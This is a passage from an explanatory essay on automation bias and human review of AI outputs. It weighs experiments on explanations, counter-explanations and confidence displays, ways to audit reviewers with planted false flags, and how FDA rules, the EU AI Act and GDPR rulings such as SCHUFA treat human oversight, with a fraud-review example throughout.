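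The researchers also tested whether people did better on a later question about the same fact, because people who have thought about an explanation should remember some of it. Only the explanation without a recommendation produced more learning than simply telling people whether they had answered correctly. People given that explanation closed on average about 34% of the gap between their first score and a perfect one, compared with 14% for people told only whether they were right, and a second experiment confirmed the difference. Answering first produced no extra learning. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that answering first may encourage people to stick to their own knowledge more than to combine it with the AI's, which would also explain why the radiologists changed so few answers.

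These experiments used a simulated AI that was always right, so they can't show whether hiding the recommendation helps people catch mistakes. The explanations also almost revealed the answer. Anyone who learns that avocados are fatty can pick the meal with the avocado, but learning that an address is new isn't enough to decide on the camera order.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (Miller, 2023) goes further by proposing "evaluative AI". The tool may help to rule out unlikely options, but the person chooses which of the remaining ones to examine and asks for the evidence for and against each. For example, the analyst might ask what evidence supports or contradicts the hypothesis that the customer is on holiday.

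Two experiments on this idea had opposite results. In *From Evidence to Decision*, 302 lay people judged whether 12 houses had low, medium or high prices, with help from a model that was wrong about half of the houses.

| What people saw | Agreed with wrong predictions | Disagreed with right ones | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 17.9 min |
| Evidence only, prediction hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% | 18.6 min |
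| Evidence for all three prices, prediction hidden | 53.3% | 24.4% | 18.1 min |

Showing the evidence for all three prices reduced agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 points and increased disagreement with right ones by about 7, without taking more time. At those rates, the design raises accuracy only if the model is wrong at least 24% of the time, even assuming that everyone who rejects a wrong prediction chooses the right price. If the model is wrong less often than that, people would be more accurate if they saw its prediction.

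Hiding the prediction also doesn't help if the evidence is misleading. For one house, all the evidence for a medium price was positive and the evidence against a high price was strong. In a follow-up where people explained their choices, everyone who saw this evidence chose medium, but the actual price was high.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit. Each of his 375 participants looked at four people and estimated the probability that each earned more than the median income. He used SHAP values to sort each person's characteristics into evidence for and against, which he presented as bars and sentences. The table gives the average squared error of the estimates. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

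| What people saw | Squared error | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence at the click of a button | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in error weren't statistically significant, but the groups with evidence took significantly longer. When participants described how they had decided, those in all the AI groups mentioned about two or fewer of the person's characteristics, compared with three in the group without AI. Hiding the recommendation therefore didn't stop people from leaving part of the reasoning to the AI.

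The number of options may explain some of the contrast. With three possible prices, people can learn something from the evidence for each one that they wouldn't learn from a single prediction. If the only options are above and below the median, evidence for one is just evidence against the other, so the display amounts to an ordinary SHAP chart without its total. A fraud analyst who must either block or approve also has only two options, unless the shop adds more specific possibilities, such as a stolen card or a customer abroad.

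### Reasons against the flag

A counter-explanation gives reasons why the machine may be wrong. Next to the 0.80, the analyst might read that the customer has ordered from this country every summer. A one-sided list of reasons can make a flag look more convincing than it is, and a counter-explanation addresses this. But it also gives her reasons to doubt correct flags, so it matters when she sees it.

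*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) varied the support people received according to how much they trusted the AI at that moment. Lay people answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct one and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

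Doctors' trust ratings predicted what they did on the next problem. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

In the adaptive versions, people saw an explanation supporting the AI's answer when their trust was 4 or lower, and a counter-explanation when it was above 8. In the table, inappropriate reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people switched to plus the share of its right answers that they rejected, counting only cases where they had first disagreed with the AI.

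| Explanation | Fall in inappropriate reliance | Rise in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting, at low trust | 9% to 38% | 10% to 19% |
| Counter-explanation, at high trust | 19% to 36% | 8% to 20% |

The ranges cover three settings, one with doctors and two with lay people. The 38% cut in mistakes is the best result among them, and it applies only to moments of low trust. Explanations shown with every problem generally helped less, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

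Part of the benefit may have come from slowing people down, because participants had to wait 15 seconds before giving a final answer whenever a supporting explanation appeared. In a separate test with lay people, a ten-second pause without any explanation reduced over-reliance when trust was high, but a message that the AI was "thinking" didn't help when trust was low. The groups may also have differed at the moments the researchers compared, because an explanation on one problem can change who has low trust on the next. Each group had only 20 doctors.

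A workplace would also have to know how much its staff trusted the machine. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer this from people's behaviour but couldn't do it accurately. An analyst could rate her trust after every payment, but that would soon become tedious. Her trust would also reflect the model's record less closely than the participants' trust did, because they learned the right answer each time and she often won't.

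### How often the machine is right

A shop could also leave out the reasons and tell the analyst how reliable the model is, but the kind of figure it gives matters. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study that compared five ways of telling 272 participants about an AI's performance. Telling them its overall accuracy, the figure systems most commonly give, didn't improve their decisions. Telling them how it had performed on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was wrong but confident. The participants who decided better didn't report understanding the system better.

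This result makes sense because an overall figure is the same for every case. About one in five payments with a score like the camera order's is fraudulent. But suppose only two of 40 such payments from long-standing customers who had ordered from abroad before were fraudulent. The analyst would then have reason to think the chance of fraud is nearer 5% than 20%, which could justify approving the order.

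But with only 40 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 17%. A stricter definition of "similar" would fit the order better but leave fewer cases to count. Someone also has to choose the definition, and the shop has to know how the earlier payments turned out.

*Engaging with AI* (2025) found that people got better at following right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones when they saw the AI's confidence in each answer. A chart of the AI's past performance didn't help, perhaps because it was one more thing to interpret. Unlike the chart, confidence and a record of similar cases both relate to the case under review. But confidence doesn't help reviewers catch the AI's confident mistakes, which is where the record of similar cases helped most.

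### Explaining only some flags

If explanations make wrong flags more persuasive, an organization could show explanations only when the model is confident and therefore more likely to be right. Kornowicz mentions a similar experiment by Ma and colleagues, in which people always saw an explanation but saw the recommendation only when the AI was more likely to be correct. They thought more independently and were less likely to over-rely on the AI.

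The objection to explaining only confident flags is that it gives the most support to confident errors. Suppose a model produces 1,000 flags. It is confident about 700, of which 10% are wrong, and unsure about 300, of which 40% are wrong. Suppose also that analysts accept 50% of wrong flags without an explanation and 60% with one.

| Explanations shown for | Wrong confident flags accepted (of 70) | Wrong unsure flags accepted (of 120) | Total |
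|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 35 | 60 | 95 |
| Confident flags only | 42 | 60 | 102 |
| All flags | 42 | 72 | 114 |

On these assumptions, the selective rule does less harm than explaining every flag, but it does not help analysts catch the model's high-confidence errors. It could make those errors worse, because analysts may learn that explanations appear only when the model's confidence is high and treat the presence of one as a reason to accept the flag. Analysts also lose the help of an explanation on the 180 low-confidence flags that are right. Khanna and colleagues' results would favour explaining all 300 low-confidence flags too, since the model is right on 60% of them, above the break-even point of about 44% in their experiment.

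A better use of selectivity might be to attach a counter-explanation or a record of similar cases to the confident flags. The study of 272 participants gives some support for attaching the record, but the counter-explanations in *Adjust for Trust* depended on the person's confidence in the AI, not the AI's confidence in its answer.

### Will reviewers open an explanation?

Many systems show the explanation only when the reviewer clicks a button. She can skip it when she doesn't need it, but she may also fail to open it when she does. Of the 91 people in Kornowicz's experiment who could click for evidence, 57 did so in all four rounds, even though everyone could earn a bonus for accuracy. Most opened the evidence for and the evidence against within a few seconds of each other, which suggests that they weren't using it to test one idea at a time.

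People may also avoid an explanation because of what it might tell them. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions of default to decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women and borrowers who weren't White, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have maximised profit. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. The avoidance faded when the explanations were described as purely financial or left out the borrowers' demographics, so effort alone can't have caused it.

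An override in this experiment could reduce profit and still be the right decision on grounds of fairness. A bank that counted only repayments would conclude that the explanations were harmful. A bank that showed explanations only when staff clicked a button might never learn that its staff objected to the model.

A second experiment found that people undervalued explanations even when these complemented what they privately knew and improved their decisions. They didn't think through how their choice would depend on the explanation's content. The fraud analyst might likewise skip a list of the model's inputs because she already has a view of the camera order, without considering that the list could show whether the model had data on last summer's orders. Low use of an explanation button is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is useless.

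### Checking reviewers at work

Most of these trials lasted no more than a few sessions. An organization has to test analysts during ordinary work to find out whether they still examine flags after six months.

The shop can check whether an analyst judges independently by planting flags it knows are false. It puts an old payment that the customer has confirmed as genuine in her queue with a score of 0.80, and records whether she rejects the flag. Her decision has no effect on the payment, so no order is blocked. Payments that the real model once flagged wrongly work best, because a random genuine payment given a high score may be much easier to recognise. The shop should also plant known frauds, since otherwise an analyst who rejected every flag would get a perfect result. Some of these frauds could be left unflagged to test for omission errors.

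How many false flags would it take to notice a decline? Suppose she used to reject 80% of them and the shop wants to detect a fall to 60%. For a comparison of two periods, the approximate number needed in each is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ is the old rejection rate and *p*₂ the new one. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a fall of this size. With the shop's figures,

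*n* = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.24) ÷ 0.04 = 78.4,

so it needs 79 planted flags in each period. The formula assumes that the flags are equally hard in both periods, that the analyst doesn't recognise them as tests, and that her decisions on them are independent of each other. Pooling several analysts would need more, because decisions by the same person tend to be alike.

If an analyst reviews 100 flags a day and two are planted, each period takes about 40 working days. At a minute per payment, the planted flags take less than an hour and a half of her time per period, but the shop could take two months to notice the problem. Detecting a smaller fall, from 80% to 70%, would require 291 planted flags per period. Analysts who know the shop plants flags may check more carefully, which is good for customers, but the test then measures how analysts work under supervision.

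Blind review uses current cases instead. The shop sends a second analyst a random sample of flagged payments, mixed with unflagged ones so that she can't assume the model suspected them all. She sees neither the score nor the first decision. If the first analyst blocked 150 of 200 flagged payments and the second would block only 120, the difference suggests that the flag influenced the first analyst, provided the two are otherwise alike. But the flag is evidence, and some of those 30 extra blocks may have stopped frauds. The shop has to find out which ones did, for example by phoning the customers, and each payment in the sample needs a second full review.

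Override rates are much easier to collect, since the computer already records every decision, but they are hard to interpret. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time and a person who follows it two thirds of the time. All of her decisions are correct if she overrides the AI only when it is wrong, but just a third are correct if she overrides it only when it is right.

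A change in the override rate is also hard to interpret. Suppose 30% of flags are wrong, and the analyst rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. Her override rate is 31%. If she starts accepting half of all flags without looking, the rate falls to about 16%. But if her organization installs a better model, with only 15% of flags wrong, the rate falls to about 21% even though she reviews flags the same way as before.

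*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between the loss caused by following the AI too much or too little and the loss caused by failing to tell good recommendations from bad. An override rate helps measure only the first, and only if the shop knows the right rate for its model. A sudden change in the rate is a good reason to plant more flags or order a blind review. Setting a target for overrides would be a mistake, because an analyst can meet it by rejecting flags at random.

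## What the law asks of the person who reviews a flag

Laws in the United States and the European Union also aim to keep people's judgement independent of a machine's output, mainly by giving them a way to learn the reasons for that output. An American law exempts some medical software from regulation as a device only if users can learn these reasons. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to help users interpret the output, and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that computers make alone. These laws give reviewers the means to catch a machine's errors, but none clearly requires proof that reviewers catch them.

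### Software that a doctor can check

In December 2016, the US Congress added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. If software qualifies under this section, it isn't legally a medical device, so its maker doesn't need the clearance or approval that many devices need before sale. According to the text on GovInfo, the US government's publications site, decision-support software must meet four conditions:

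- It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from tests and sensors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's details or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It enables her to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that her maker-intended use of it isn't to rely primarily on them.

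Under the first condition, programs that read mammograms, chest X-rays or electrocardiograms don't qualify for the exemption, however well they explain their output. The exemption matters more for software that works from written records, such as a program that warns when two drugs interact.

The FDA (2026), which regulates medical devices, explains how it applies these conditions in guidance that it revised on 6 January and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the revision replaced a 2022 version. For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that makers identify the software's inputs and describe in plain language how they developed and tested it. The output should also include relevant facts about the patient and point out missing data. These are recommendations, so a maker can meet the condition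 in another way.

One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It analyses the patient's record and the radiologist's report, not the image itself. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but it fails the fourth condition because the doctor can't tell which information it used, whether the training data resemble her patients, or which variables most influenced its recommendations.

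Another example, for kidney failure, meets the condition. The software lists treatment options and shows how the patient's details match the criteria in a named guideline. A doctor can check this against the guideline and the patient's record. A summary of the statistical method would be harder to use, because it gives her nothing to compare with the patient.

### Automation bias in the American guidance

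The FDA takes automation bias into account, including errors of commission and omission. It considers the bias stronger in urgent situations, when the doctor has too little time to weigh other information. Software for time-critical decisions, such as a sepsis or stroke alarm, therefore can't meet the fourth condition and remains a device.

This limit predates the 2026 revision. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA moved the limit from the third condition to the fourth without changing its overall approach, and still hasn't defined "time critical". The examples partly clarify the term. A tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from her blood pressure and smoking history may escape enforcement, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours won't.

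The rule is sensible even though the evidence is mixed. A doctor with no time to read the basis for a recommendation can't review it. But the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment switched from right answers to the program's wrong ones as often with a countdown as without one, so more time doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will catch an error.

The FDA normally expects exempt software to offer options, because a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction fails the third condition. However, it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives only one recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Makers therefore don't have to pad a list with bad treatments. But if the software wrongly excludes the right treatment, the doctor sees no alternative that might make her reconsider.

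Under the exemption, the doctor's review partly replaces the FDA's. This is reasonable for a drug alert that the doctor can check against a published label. It is harder to defend for a complicated model, because explanations of such models often fail to help people catch errors. The FDA says developers may need usability testing, but only "in some cases". Even then, a test could show that doctors find and understand the explanation without showing that they reject wrong recommendations.

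The government can remove the exemption from a software function if it finds that using the function is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. It must publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comments. Under section 520(o), it must also consider whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for the recommendation. The government therefore has to find the evidence of harm, possibly after doctors have started using the software.

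### Interpreting the output under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the provider develops an AI system or has it developed, and the deployer uses it. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, include information that helps explain its output.

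*Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, decide not to follow it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. A hospital or bank could use a SHAP chart to help them interpret the output, but the Act doesn't require any particular kind of explanation.

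Knowing about automation bias doesn't necessarily protect a person from it, and the cockpit experiments gave mixed results on whether training helps. A warning in the manual might help somewhat, but it can't replace a workflow that gives the reviewer the time and evidence needed to check a flag.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* similarly argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a deployer can give its staff only 30 seconds per case, even if the provider has written an excellent warning. Article 26 does require deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and an impossible workload could breach that duty. But the awareness duty is hard to enforce, because an inspector can't easily tell what a reviewer was aware of when she accepted a wrong flag.

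The Act's strictest oversight rule is for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. *EU AI Act human oversight* stresses that it wouldn't be enough for one person to confirm the match and another to countersign. The rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

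Two people who check separately can still make the same mistakes, because both may find the same faces hard to tell apart. The risk is greater if both see the machine's match before they look at the faces, because the match may mislead them both.

Under Article 86, if a deployer relies on the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly harms someone, that person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. To answer honestly, a bank would have to know how much the score influenced its loan officer. The officer's own account may not settle this, since the pilots in Mosier's experiment remembered signs of an engine fire that were not there.

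The right covers uses that the Act lists in an annex, such as credit scoring and hiring. It generally doesn't cover a patient whose scan a program has flagged. The annex's credit entry excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so the camera shop's model probably isn't high-risk under that entry.

Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including many medical devices. Regulators therefore have no record yet of how well Articles 13 and 14 work in practice.

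### When a score becomes the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

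An organization might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores and sends them to lenders. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculates scores, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It argued that the lenders made the actual decisions.

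The CJEU ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application when the score was low. The score therefore played a determining role, even though the bank, rather than the company that produced the score, formally refused the loan.

The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant couldn't demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the bank generally couldn't give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. A loan officer at the bank who sees a missed payment next to a low score can't tell whether the score already includes it, which is the same problem the radiologist has with an unexplained flag.

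Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, points out that the conclusion depends on a factual finding about how lenders use the scores. The judgment is unusual among these rules because it depends on what people do with a machine's output, and their formal power to reject that output counts for little.

A high refusal rate doesn't prove that the score caused the refusals. Suppose two banks each refuse 97 of 100 applicants with low scores. Without seeing the scores, officers at the first bank would have refused 95 of the 97, and officers at the second only 50. The score therefore changed two decisions at the first bank and 47 at the second, although the refusal rates are identical. To measure the score's effect, a bank would need to record its officers' decisions before they see the score, or have a comparison group that never sees it.

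It is also unclear how far the ruling applies when the same company calculates and reviews the score. The camera shop can explain its own model, so the gap that concerned the CJEU doesn't arise in the same way. But if its analysts block nearly every flagged payment without examining it, a customer could still argue that the decision is automated in substance. He would also have to show that being refused a camera affects him significantly enough.

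### What the rejected customer can learn

In February 2025, the CJEU considered what a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was actually good.

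The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, explains that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because it isn't a concise and intelligible explanation. If the company claims the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

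The CJEU suggested that a company could tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A SHAP chart doesn't show this, since subtracting a feature's bar from the score can give the wrong result. The company would do better to run the model again with the changed input.

This explanation goes to the customer, but it can also improve the review. If she learns that a new device raised the score, she can reply that she has just replaced her phone. The reviewer then has evidence from outside the model, which is more useful than reading the same data again. This check works only when a customer complains, and only after the machine has already affected her.

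### Jurors and the doctor who overrules a flag

A reviewer also has to consider how a court will judge her decision. In a 2026 experiment, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had overruled an AI flag that turned out to be correct. Nearly 75% found that she had failed in her duty of care when she had read the scan once, compared with 53% when she had read it twice. If the groups were about equal in size, the difference of 22 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33 points, so it probably isn't due to chance.

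These verdicts give radiologists a reason to agree with a flag even when they think it is wrong. Overruling a correct flag can leave a cancer untreated and lead to a lawsuit in which the flag is evidence against the radiologist. Accepting a wrong flag tends to result in an unnecessary scan, which is less likely to end up in court.

Suppose an unnecessary scan does 1 unit of harm and a missed disease does 19 units of harm to the patient. A doctor who considers only these harms should order the scan when the chance of disease is above 1 ÷ (1 + 19) = 5%. Now suppose that every patient whose disease she misses will sue, that her chance of losing equals the share of mock jurors who blamed the radiologist, and that she minds losing a lawsuit as much as a further 40 units of harm.

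| Readings before overruling | Expected cost of losing a lawsuit | Her threshold for ordering a scan |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.75 × 40 = 30 | 1 ÷ (1 + 19 + 30) = 2.0% |
| Two | 0.53 × 40 = 21 | 1 ÷ (1 + 19 + 21) = 2.4% |

With either workflow, she orders a scan for a patient whose chance of disease she puts at 3%, though the consequences for patients alone don't justify it. The second reading only slightly weakens the incentive. The actual pressure could be much smaller, because patients often don't sue, and real juries deliberate and hear expert witnesses. The two percentages don't measure how much the flag adds to her liability, because jurors might also blame a doctor who missed the same disease without any AI.

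Pressure to agree with flags could save lives if the program catches cancers that the radiologist tends to miss. But the pressure is the same whether or not she has good evidence against a particular flag, so it works against the purpose of the American exemption, which assumes that doctors will rely mainly on their own judgement.

A hospital could protect its radiologists by having them read every scan twice, but this would use up some of the time that AI saves. If they did the first reading before seeing the flag, the hospital would also have a record of their independent judgement. They could still defer to the program on the second reading for fear of a lawsuit.

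### Could catch errors, or does catch them?

| Rule | What it examines | What a reviewer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| American exemption | Whether the software is meant to let her review the basis | Accept a wrong recommendation without reading the basis |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Whether she can interpret and override the output | Understand the system and still miss its errors |
| GDPR, Article 22 after SCHUFA | Whether the decision draws strongly on the score | Depart from the score at random |

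The SCHUFA judgment comes closest to examining reviewers' behaviour, but a reviewer can be independent in this legal sense without catching errors. If a loan officer approves 30 of every 100 low-scoring applicants by drawing lots, the bank no longer refuses such applicants in almost all cases, but she is no better at finding the ones whose scores are wrong.

The AI Act gives regulators more room to ask for evidence. Human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the Act sets separate duties on risk management and accuracy (*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, 2025). A regulator could argue that a provider can't know whether oversight reduces these risks without testing it on people. But Article 14 describes what overseers must be *able* to do, and doesn't set a minimum share of errors they must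 catch.

A stricter law could require deployers to plant known false flags among real cases and report the results. It would also have to define a passing score. Suppose one reviewer rejects 80% of false flags and 10% of correct ones, while another rejects 95% of false flags and 40% of correct ones. If 300 of 1,000 flags are false, the first reviewer makes 130 mistakes and the second makes 295. If the law only required reviewers to catch 90% of false flags, the second would pass and the first would fail, so it would also need to limit how many correct flags a reviewer may reject.
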